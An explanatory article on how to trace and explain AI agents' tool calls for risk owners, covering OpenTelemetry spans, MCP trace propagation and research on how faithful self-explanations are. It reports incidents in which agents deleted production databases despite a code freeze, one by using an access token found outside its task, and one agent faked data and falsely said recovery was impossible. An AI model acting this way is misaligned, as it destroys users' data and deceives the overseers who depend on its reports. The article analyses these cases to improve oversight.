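# Tracing and explaining the tool calls of AI agents for the people responsible for risk

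## How an agent calls a tool, and what a risk owner needs to know

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by operating other software. The model produces text, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as querying a database, making a payment, sending an email or changing a file. Companies use agents for customer support, programming, research and office administration. When an agent does damage, the person accountable for it will want to know what the agent did, which step went wrong and why the agent took that step. Most of the evidence is in the agent's tool calls, because almost everything an agent does to the outside world passes through them.

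### One tool call, step by step

A tool is an operation that a developer makes available to the model. A tool call is structured model output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The model cannot carry out the call itself. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model emits a request, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation.

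In this invented example, an online shop's customer-service agent has three tools: `look_up_orders`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. A customer, Maria Lopez, writes that her lamp arrived broken and asks for her money back. This is a common task. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for GPT models, lists refunding a lost order among the things a developer might let a model do.

The work begins in the scaffold, meaning the software and fixed prompt text around the model. The scaffold assembles a context, which is all the text the model will process: the shop's instructions, Maria's message, and a name, a description and a parameter schema for each tool. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface builds the tool definitions and the developer's instructions into one system prompt. The model never receives the code behind a tool. If `issue_refund` does something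 its description leaves out, the model has no way to take that into account. (The wording of this metadata also affects which tool a model picks, a subject with experiments of its own.)

The model then generates its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how this works. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token, often by a random draw. That token is added to the context, and the computation runs again. The model generates a tool call in the same way as a sentence.

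In the example, the model first generates a call to `look_up_orders` with the surname Lopez. The scaffold runs the query and appends the result, which contains two orders: number 4471, Maria's lamp, and number 4417, a lamp that a stranger called Marco Lopez bought the same week. The scaffold sends the model everything so far plus this result, and the model generates:

```
{ "id": "call_02",
  "name": "issue_refund",
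  "input": { "order_id": "4417", "amount": 89.00 } }
```

The order number should have been 4471. The two numbers share their first two digits, so the wrong call differs from the right one by a token or two. The scaffold checks the call against the schema, which requires an order number and an amount, and finds both. The payment system refunds Marco and returns a success message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* notes that the `id` field lets the software match each result to its call. On the next round, the model generates a `send_email` call to tell Maria her money is on its way. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without another tool call.

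Hydari and Iqbal write one round of this loop as

S<sub>r</sub> → Y<sub>r</sub> → A<sub>r</sub> → O<sub>r</sub> → S<sub>r+1</sub>

where S is the agent's state (the goal, the conversation, retrieved material, available tools and environment), Y the text the model generates, A the action the scaffold parses out of that text, and O what comes back. A run is the whole chain from request to end.

Web search and a few other tools work differently. Anthropic runs them on its own servers, sometimes several times, and sends the developer's code a list of what ran and what came back. The developer therefore depends on Anthropic for that part of the record.

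OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already know, which could have prevented Marco's refund. If Maria had picked her order from a menu, the shop's code could have passed the order number itself and left the model to decide only whether to refund. This works when the software knows the right answer in advance, but companies often use agents for cases where it doesn't.

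A later correction does not fully undo such a mistake. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) built test workflows that included a refund task with two order records, and planted errors such as picking the wrong order. When a repair step ran only after the final check failed, the end state was correct in 99 percent of 96 samples. But only 50 percent of samples were free of unsafe operations, the same share as with no repair, because the agent had already changed the wrong order.

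### Who the risk owner is, and what the others can see

In risk management, the person who must answer for the refund is called the risk owner. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* reproduces the definition from an earlier ISO guide from 2009, which ends with "a risk" instead. The older wording fits practice a little better, because people usually own particular risks. At the shop, the owner of the risk of wrong refunds might be the head of customer operations. She can cap refunds, require human approval above a certain sum or take the tool away from the agent. Someone who takes the blame but cannot change the refund limit is not a risk owner in ISO's sense, because the definition requires authority as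 well as accountability.

She probably did not build the agent, and she certainly did not train the model. Suppose the shop rents its model from a provider over the internet. Access to the evidence then divides roughly like this:

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of the agent | Scaffold, tool code, contexts, tool calls and results | The model's internal computation; its full written reasoning |
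| Model provider | The context of each request, the full output, the internal computation | The code behind the shop's tools; events in the payment system beyond the returned result |
| Risk owner | Refund ledger, complaints, and the logs or dashboards that the developer supplies | Contexts and scaffold, unless she asks for them and can read them |
| Outside auditor | What the shop and its suppliers hand over | Anything they did not record or do not disclose |

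The written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts may not be available to read, though people tend to assume it is. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A developer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but on most of the company's current models the default is an empty field. An encrypted copy of the full text travels with the conversation so that the model can continue from it. On several recent models, Anthropic says, only the account that created this copy, or a linked one, can use it, and nobody who inspects the transcript can read it. An auditor with the complete transcript of Maria's case might therefore find no readable reasoning in it. The risk owner would get a summary at best, and only if the developer had switched summaries on before the refund went out.

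### Three questions

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that practitioners who deal with agents ask "what failed, where, and why", and that older methods for explaining single predictions do not answer these questions. For tool calls, the questions are what happened, which step caused it, and why the agent chose this tool and these arguments. Each question corresponds to a property that a system can have to varying degrees.

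Observability is how well someone can work out what a system did from the data it produces. If the shop stores every tool call with its arguments and result, anyone can see that the agent refunded order 4417 and then wrote to Maria. Engineers usually keep this data as a trace, a linked record of one run.

Debuggability is how easily someone can find and test the cause of a failure. The refund call moved the money, but the error may have started one step earlier, when a search by surname returned a stranger's order. An engineer would need the saved context to test this, either by restarting the run just after the lookup with Marco's order deleted from the result, or by repeating the refund step twenty times with the result unchanged.

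Explainability is how well someone can give the true reasons for a choice in terms a person can use. The model may have produced 4417 because that order was first in the list, because the shop's instructions contained a sample order with a similar number, or because an unlikely token was sampled by chance. These possible causes need different fixes, but the stored tool call does not show which one is correct.

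A developer can ask the model to explain its choice by adding a "reason" parameter to `issue_refund`. Anthropic's advice on tool definitions allows this, provided the developer requests a short explanation or supporting evidence (a request for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal). The model might fill it with "order matches the customer's name and item", but it could write the same sentence if it had chosen the order for its place in the list. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what caused the choice, and a fluent sentence is no evidence of it. Chaduvula and colleagues likewise treat written reasoning as a self-report that can diverge from the real causes, especially when tool results largely determine what the agent does next. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the action and result that followed, so that mismatches show. In Maria's case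 the comparison would expose the error, since order 4417 does not carry her first name, but it would not show what caused the error.

### Why ordinary logs fall short

Operators of conventional software rely on logs of events, error codes and response times. Wang and colleagues give two examples of agent failures that such monitoring misses. In the first, a medical scheduling agent is told to keep a patient's appointment until a new slot is certain, but it cancels first and then finds no slot. Every call can still return a success code. In the second, an expense agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the record shows a normal path from receipt to payment. Marco's refund is another failure of this kind, since nothing crashed.

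A fuller log would contain the order number, so someone could spot the mismatch, but it would not explain why the agent chose that refund. Explaining a conventional program's action takes both the log and the code. If a hand-written program had refunded Marco, an engineer could have found the line of code that matches orders by surname and fully explained the refund to the risk owner. A language model has no such line; its choice comes from arithmetic on a very large number of learned weights, and nobody can read the rule from them.

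Chance adds to the difficulty, because the decoder may draw tokens at random and the same request can then lead to different actions. Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, in which six models each attempted 19 office-type tasks ten times (1,140 runs) at the default randomness setting of most providers. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so the variation came from the models' side. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity between repeated runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments. The second figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a step at which two runs called different tools counts as zero agreement on arguments. When runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 percent of the time.

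Yagubyan also found that variation in arguments did not predict failure, and calls it benign. Applying that conclusion to refunds would be risky, because much of the variation was in the wording of searches or the capitalization of names, whereas an order number has only one right value. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind today's. Results can vary more on longer tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on real business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between reaching the same outcome each time and taking the same steps to get there, and notes that varying sequences of actions make compliance auditing harder. An auditor who reruns Maria's request and sees a correct refund learns little about the run that went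 wrong.

In principle, an engineer can repeat the draw exactly. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the model, context, decoder settings, random-number state and numerical environment together fully determine the output. But a customer of a hosted model rarely controls all of these. For instance, the way a provider groups requests into batches can shift the probabilities slightly before the draw.

The context is even harder to hold fixed, because it changes with every step. The refund call depended on the lookup result, which depended on the search term the model had generated. The order records change too. Once Marco has his refund, `look_up_orders` will list 4417 as refunded, so an agent that runs again tomorrow will face a different choice. Chaduvula and colleagues offer some evidence that problems build up during a run. On airline customer-service tasks, a judge model flagged inconsistent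 tracking of the situation in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones. The sample was small (50 tasks) and the association does not establish a cause, but it is consistent with an agent's working notes becoming less accurate until the agent makes a harmful call. To examine that call, an investigator needs the context exactly as the model received it, including the instructions and the tool list, which an ordinary event log leaves out.

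### Evidence from inside the model

Some researchers study the model's computation instead of its text to find the reasons behind a choice. At each layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. It computes the scores for the next token from the last of these vectors, so anything in the context that favours `issue_refund` over `send_email` has to act through hidden states.

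A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states, such as which tool the model is about to call. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the hidden states contain that information. The model may not use it, however, so Chaduvula and colleagues describe such evidence as typically correlational.

Steering directly tests whether a vector influences the model's choice of action. The researcher adds the vector to a hidden state while the model runs and observes whether the output changes, for example from sending an email to issuing a refund. A change shows that the added vector can affect the choice, but a large enough vector may do so through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

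Both methods require access to the model's internals. The shop rents its model, so it can use neither, and its risk owner would have to rely on the provider. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has this access, and Wang and colleagues propose that such companies record hidden states and token scores as part of routine monitoring.

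## A deleted database: the agent's own account against the record

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a company that runs a community and events for software founders. Replit is a browser-based service that builds applications from instructions in ordinary language. After the deletion, the agent generated a detailed confession, and news reports repeated parts of it as fact.

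SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app without a developer and posting about it on X. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. A day later he complained that Replit's agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and then he found that the database was gone. By SaaStr's count, it held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which forbade the agent to change anything without his permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

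The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a freeze. The agent could also write to the live data because Replit's apps used a single database for development and for real customers. Replit acknowledged the shared database in a later announcement, which the news index PulseAugur excerpts. Lemkin had assumed that development and customer data were separate.

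The agent's account changed as the conversation went on. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent said the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. In another message, the agent admitted running `npm run db:push` without permission because it had "panicked". (A script with that name usually changes a database's tables to match the application's code, which can delete the data in them.) Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its violations. When questioned further, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking", and it rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100.

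The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr's post calls the agent's claim deception, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, which alone could explain a wrong answer. Either way, the claim put the data at risk, because someone who believes recovery is impossible may not attempt it.

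Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it "unacceptable". The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and gave the agent access to the documentation. It also announced a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without it editing the code. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin said that on 20 July the agent had violated another freeze seconds after he posted that such freezes were unenforceable.

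### What the records could settle

The agent's messages mix statements about events with statements about reasons, and the two kinds need different evidence.

| What the agent told Lemkin | What could check it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something cleared the database between sessions | Command and database logs | Contradicted by the agent's later messages and by Masad |
| It ran `npm run db:push` without permission | Command log and chat history | Masad confirmed the deletion, but the statement Fortune quotes names no command |
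| Rollback was impossible | Trying it | False |
| Its database queries had come back empty | Log of queries and results | Known only from the agent |
| It panicked | Nothing in an ordinary log | Known only from the agent |

The agent said it saw empty query results before it ran the destructive command. If so, either the records were already gone or the agent was querying the wrong place. In the first case, the command in the confession did not delete the data, and Replit would have had another fault to find. Two timestamped log entries would probably have settled the order. Fortune, The Register and SaaStr rely on the chat messages and Masad's statement, and none of them cites such a log. SaaStr's list of causes repeats the story about panic and empty queries, with only the word "panicked" in quotation marks.

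A similar incident in 2026 left a better record. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some rental firms could not find bookings for people who had come to collect their cars. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the exact command, a single request telling the hosting company Railway to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, includes the same command, so the evidence for the deletion does not depend on the agent's own account.

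Crane could also explain how the deletion was possible. He writes, in a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that the token could also delete volumes. Crane adds, in the copy of his post on Readwise, that Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. Railway later recovered the data, and daily.dev reports that deletions through Railway's interface can now be reversed for 48 hours.

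It is less clear why the agent sent the request. When Crane asked, the agent generated a confession, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints at length. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) and had not read Railway's documentation. A complete list of tool calls would show whether the agent had opened the documentation. It could not confirm the guess, because the command identifies the volume but does not record what the agent believed about what else used it.

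The confession also quotes rules the agent was working under, including one against guessing. If those rules were in the context when Crane asked, the model could have matched them to the known outcome without having considered them before acting, so quoting them would not show remorse or that the agent knowingly broke them. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

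### Where an explanation after the fact comes from

When Lemkin asked his question, the model generated its reply from the conversation so far, just as the shop's model generated a refund for Marco Lopez. It had no stored reasons to look up. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give this as their first reason for doubting self-explanations, which are the reasons a model gives for its choices when asked. They argue that the model generates these explanations by the same process as its other output, without information about how it produced the earlier output.

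When an agent explains an earlier tool call, the hidden states of earlier tokens feed into each new one and may carry traces of whatever drove the choice. But the model no longer has its scores for the tokens it might have picked instead, or the random draw that selected each token. In a long session, the scaffold may also have cut or summarized older messages before anyone asks for an explanation. A self-explanation therefore probably contains a little inside information and a lot of inference that any reader of the transcript could make.

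Lemkin's transcript biased that inference toward agreeing with him. Tom's Hardware reports that he had been calling the agent "Replie" and, the day before he discovered the deletion, had told it to write an apology email. When he asked about the database, he already stated that the agent had deleted it without permission during a freeze, which left the agent little to do except agree. The blogger Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, thinks that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. Herrewijnen and colleagues list sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, among the reasons why explanations mislead. They also cite research in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. An instruction such as "list every command you ran on the database, with its output" would have given the agent less to agree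 with, and Lemkin could have checked the reply line by line.

### Do self-explanations predict behaviour?

If a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict what the model will do next, the explanation should be more than a plausible story. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help in this way on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model yes-or-no questions, drawn mostly from well-known datasets, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to quit, and asked it to explain its answers. They then paired each case with another from the same data that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. Five other models predicted how the first model would answer the second case, once without seeing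 its explanation and once with it. The test covered 7,000 pairs of cases.

Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33 percent. A gain of 100 percent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Accuracy improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

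So self-explanations do carry information, and Mayne and colleagues also tested how much of it comes from inside the model. They replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer to the same question. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude 4.5 models, it went from 30.2 to 28.0 percent. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and they are probably right, since it appeared in all five families. But the replacement explanations still produced around nine tenths of the gain, so another capable model could supply most of what makes a self-explanation useful, at least on these tasks.

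Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, and their rate ranged from about 6 percent for the best models to 15 percent for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Anyone who had read the stated principle would have confidently predicted that the car would continue straight, and nothing in the wording showed that this prediction would be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

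There are several reasons to expect less from an agent's confession than from these explanations. The models were classifying short descriptions, with no tools and no long history. The researchers varied the order, so some explanations came before the answers, whereas Lemkin's agent was explaining something it had already done. The models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and nobody was accusing them of anything. The gain also depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8 percent on diabetes cases and 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case, and an investigator usually has one bad case to explain.

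Randomness in the models' answers accounts for part of the shortfall. The researchers estimated the highest gain any predictor could reach for two of the models. The ceiling was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, against a measured gain of 35.6 percent, and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, against a measured 34.9 percent. Most of the shortfall for these two models therefore had other causes.

Another way to test a self-explanation is to ask the model what change to the input would have changed its answer, and then make that change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. In one of their two tasks, a model labelled a film review as positive or negative, edited the review as little as possible to flip its own label, and then labelled the edited version. The researchers counted the edit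 as faithful if the label flipped. Larger models succeeded more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate.

In one condition, the model had to name the key evidence for its label before editing. Its edits then became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the label less often. This should worry anyone who collects explanations for a report, because the explanations looked better to a human reader while matching the model's behaviour less well. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such counterfactuals are useful evidence about behaviour but "should not be treated as direct access" to a model's reasoning.

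Even a successful flip is fairly weak evidence. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" will turn most reviews negative, whatever produced the first label. Herrewijnen and colleagues object more broadly to tests that alter the input, because language models can respond to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. A different output after an edit may therefore have little to do with the reason the edit was supposed to test. Mayne and colleagues mostly used real cases instead of artificial edits, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

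### Asking can change the choice

If investigators question the agent before it acts, in the hope of a better explanation, the question becomes part of the context and can alter the action it is meant to explain. Separate experiments examine what written reasoning before a call reveals.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested whether asking a model if it needs a tool changes whether it calls one. They gave four small open-weight models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models handled each request both as usual and after first answering yes or no to whether a tool was necessary. Asking first changed whether the model called the tool on 21 to 35 percent of factual questions and on 18 to 49 percent of arithmetic problems, where Qwen3-8B changed the most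 (49.27 percent).

The answers were also poor guides to whether the model needed the tool. Cheng and colleagues had each model try every problem ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then measured how well the yes-or-no answers matched these results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Scores on arithmetic ranged from 0.07 to 0.23. On the factual questions, one model scored slightly below zero, and another, Llama-3.1-8B, answered "no" every time, although by this test it needed the tool on more than a quarter of them.

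Yet the models often acted in line with the answer they had just given. Qwen3-8B acted against its own yes-or-no answer on only 2 percent of arithmetic problems. Someone who saw it answer that it needed no calculator, and then saw it not use one, would naturally conclude that the answer explained the action. In a sense it did, but only because the question had prompted the answer. Without the question, the model would often have acted differently.

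These models are much weaker than the ones companies now use as agents, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this question from the effect of adding any extra turn. The change might well be smaller elsewhere. But a developer who adds a "reason" field to `issue_refund`, or an instruction to justify each call, should test the agent again, because it may no longer issue the same refunds.

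### How a risk owner can use a self-explanation

An agent's self-explanation is best treated as a hypothesis. It is worth keeping because it has some predictive value and takes almost no effort to obtain. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people evaluate such explanations as arguments. They add that for fully autonomous agents in high-stakes settings, explanations are not enough without monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

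If the head of customer operations at the online shop receives a confession like the one Lemkin got from his agent, she can have someone check every statement about events against the logs, starting with anything that affects recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent's claims instead of relying on them. If he had accepted what the agent said about rollback, SaaStr might have lost its data for good.

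To check an agent's stated reason, an engineer has to turn it into a prediction. If empty query results made Replit's agent run the command, it should run the command much less often given the same context with normal results. If the PocketOS agent deleted the volume because it misjudged the scope, a line in the context stating that the volume also held production data should have stopped it. The engineer can test either prediction by replaying the run with the changed context, if the original context was saved. It would also help to ask a different model to explain the agent's action from the transcript. If its explanation differs from the agent's, the engineer has a second hypothesis to test. Agreement is only weak support, because both may be making the same inference from the same text.

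Without a saved context, the agent's stated reason remains untested, so the incident report should attribute that reason to the agent instead of listing it as the cause. She should also be careful about fixes that work only if the reason is true. Telling the agent not to panic would help only if panic contributed to the deletion, whereas separating the development database from the live one protects customers' records whatever made the agent run the command.

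## What a standard trace of an agent run records

SaaStr never published a timestamped record of what the agent queried and ran before the company's database disappeared. Developers can use an existing format for such records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products accept, publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for what a program reports about its own work. One set covers generative AI, including agents and their tool calls. If two companies' agents follow it, an auditor can search both companies' records for the same field names.

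This set still has the status "Development", so names can still change. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. They were previously part of OpenTelemetry's general conventions, which included AI changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Version 1.37, for instance, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names unless someone opts in to the new ones, so a dashboard that searches for one name can miss data recorded under the other. A risk owner who hears that an agent "supports OpenTelemetry" should therefore ask which version.

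### The refund as a tree of spans

A span is a record of one timed operation. It has a name, a start and end time, a status, its own identifier, the identifier of its parent span, and a set of named values called attributes. Spans that share a trace identifier make up a trace, and the parent identifiers link them into a tree.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the `invoke_agent` span, which covers one invocation of an agent. A call to a conversational model produces a `chat` span, and running a tool produces an `execute_tool` span. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows these spans in Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot, with `invoke_agent` at the top and the `chat` and `execute_tool` spans as its children.

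The trace of Maria Lopez's refund would look roughly like this, with invented values. Lines marked with a plus sign appear only if the developer has turned on content capture.

```
invoke_agent refund_agent         0.0–9.2 s   conversation conv_318
├─ chat model-x                   0.0–1.8 s   tokens: 1,450 in, 30 out
├─ execute_tool look_up_orders    1.8–2.0 s   call_01
│    + arguments  {"surname": "Lopez"}
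│    + result     4417 (Marco Lopez), 4471 (Maria Lopez)
├─ chat model-x                   2.0–3.9 s   tokens: 1,690 in, 45 out
├─ execute_tool issue_refund      3.9–4.7 s   call_02
│    + arguments  {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 89.00}
│    + result     {"status": "success"}
├─ chat model-x                   4.7–7.6 s   tokens: 1,760 in, 90 out
├─ execute_tool send_email        7.6–7.9 s   call_03
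│    + arguments  {"to": "Maria Lopez", "body": "Your refund ..."}
│    + result     {"status": "sent"}
└─ chat model-x                   7.9–9.2 s   tokens: 1,870 in, 25 out
```

The main attributes behind this tree have different requirement levels, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out for tools:

| Attribute | Content | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
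| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of operation, such as `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model the application asked for | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Token counts | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_02` | Recommended if available |
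| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Order number and amount; the tool's reply | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Instructions, conversation, model output | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Every tool the model could have chosen | Opt-in |

Without the plus lines, an investigator can tell that the agent looked up orders before it issued a refund, that it emailed someone afterwards, how long each step took, which model it used and that no tool reported an error. This is often enough for a slow or crashing agent, but not for Marco's refund, because a correct refund to Maria would have produced the same spans in the same order. The mistake is visible in the plus lines, where order 4417 carries Marco's name.

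The same limit would have applied at SaaStr. A default trace might have recorded that the agent queried a database and then ran a command, with the exact time of each, but not the text of the command or whether the query returned any results.

The tree also has a small structural weakness, because the `issue_refund` span is a sibling of the `chat` span that led to it rather than its child. The tool span includes the call identifier, but the `chat` span includes it only in the output messages, which are opt-in. In a default trace, an investigator therefore has to match tool calls to model calls by their order in time. This is reliable here because no two steps overlap, but it is less reliable for an agent that makes several model calls at once.

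### Why prompts and arguments are off by default

OpenTelemetry tells developers of tracing software not to capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, but to offer a setting that turns this on. Its reasons are privacy and cost. The content is often sensitive, regulation may restrict where a company stores it, and people allowed to see operational data are not always allowed to see customers' data. At the shop, any engineer who investigates slow responses can probably open any trace and, if content capture is on, read Maria's complaint and address.

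The cost grows faster than one might expect, because the model receives the whole conversation again at every round. The four model calls in the refund received 1,450, 1,690, 1,760 and 1,870 tokens. Saving each context in full therefore means storing 6,770 tokens for a conversation that ends at 1,895. If the first context has *c* tokens and each round adds *d*, then *n* rounds store

nc + dn(n − 1)/2

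tokens of input. A coding agent that starts at 2,000 tokens and adds 500 in each of 200 rounds would store about 10.4 million, although its last context is only about 100,000 tokens long. An operator can save just the new part of each round, but then has to record separately whenever the scaffold cuts or summarizes older messages.

OpenTelemetry gives developers three ways to handle content. The default is to record none. Developers can also put the content on the spans, which suits testing before release, or keep it in a separate store and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. It would also suit the shop best, because engineers could use the traces while only an authorized investigator could open the conversations. The upload step can also remove card numbers before anything reaches the store.

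A separate store also helps with sampling. Many operators keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, so the trace of a disputed refund may not exist. OpenTelemetry says that tracing software with an upload step should send content to that step whether or not the sampler keeps the span. But its text still has only a to-do note for a common way to record the references, so for now each company has to devise its own link from a span to the stored conversation.

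Even "content capture is on" can mean several things. Tracing software may truncate or filter messages, and the tool definitions are large enough that OpenTelemetry advises against recording them by default. Anyone who wants to know why the agent chose `issue_refund` needs those definitions, since they are part of what the model received. (How complete a record must be to serve as audit evidence is a separate question.)

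### Following a call into an MCP server

So far, the shop's own code has run every tool. Many agents instead use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets an application offer a model the tools on independently built servers. If the shop's payments team moves `issue_refund` onto an MCP server, the agent's trace shows only that a call went out and a reply came back. AI Engineer's *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary*, based on a talk by Alex Volkov and Benjamin Eckel, opens with this loss of visibility, which means an operator cannot tell whether a failure lies in the agent, the call or the remote server.

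Context propagation reconnects the two sides. The application adds a short value called `traceparent` to the request's `_meta` field, which holds data about the request. An MCP proposal gives this example:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two digits are the format version. Next come the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag which indicates that the caller is recording this trace. The server reads the value, opens a span of its own with the same trace identifier, and enters the calling span as its parent. It then sends an updated value to any service it calls. In the naming pattern that Elastic describes, the server's span combines the protocol method with the tool name, and the refund branch becomes:

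```
execute_tool issue_refund          agent
└─ tools/call issue_refund         payments team's MCP server
   └─ POST /refunds                payment provider's interface
```

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 standardized the names of the fields that carry trace context. Its changelog lists this as a minor change, but if one library writes `traceparent` and another looks for `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, the server finds no context and starts an unrelated trace. The release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also announce that MCP's own logging feature is being phased out, with OpenTelemetry as a replacement, and that the protocol no longer has sessions. Operators can therefore no longer group calls by session identifier and depend more on trace context or their own identifiers.

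According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, an application must now resend a request under a new identifier if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. If the request was for a refund, the first attempt may already have moved the money. An investigator could then find two refund requests after a single tool call by the model, and would want the trace to show whether the second request was a retry or a new call.

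The chain can break in several places. A server has to extract the context, and not every server does. According to the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, Strands' server-side support with version 1.x of the official `mcp` package covers only servers in the same process as the agent, while version 2.x passes the context along natively. A gateway may also drop the field. And an outside company that runs a server will normally send its spans to its own monitoring system. If that company cooperates, it and the shop can later match their records using the shared trace identifier, but until then the shop's tree stops at the call. A branch that stops because the server ignored `traceparent` looks the same as one where the server had nothing more to do.

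### Authority that outlasts a run

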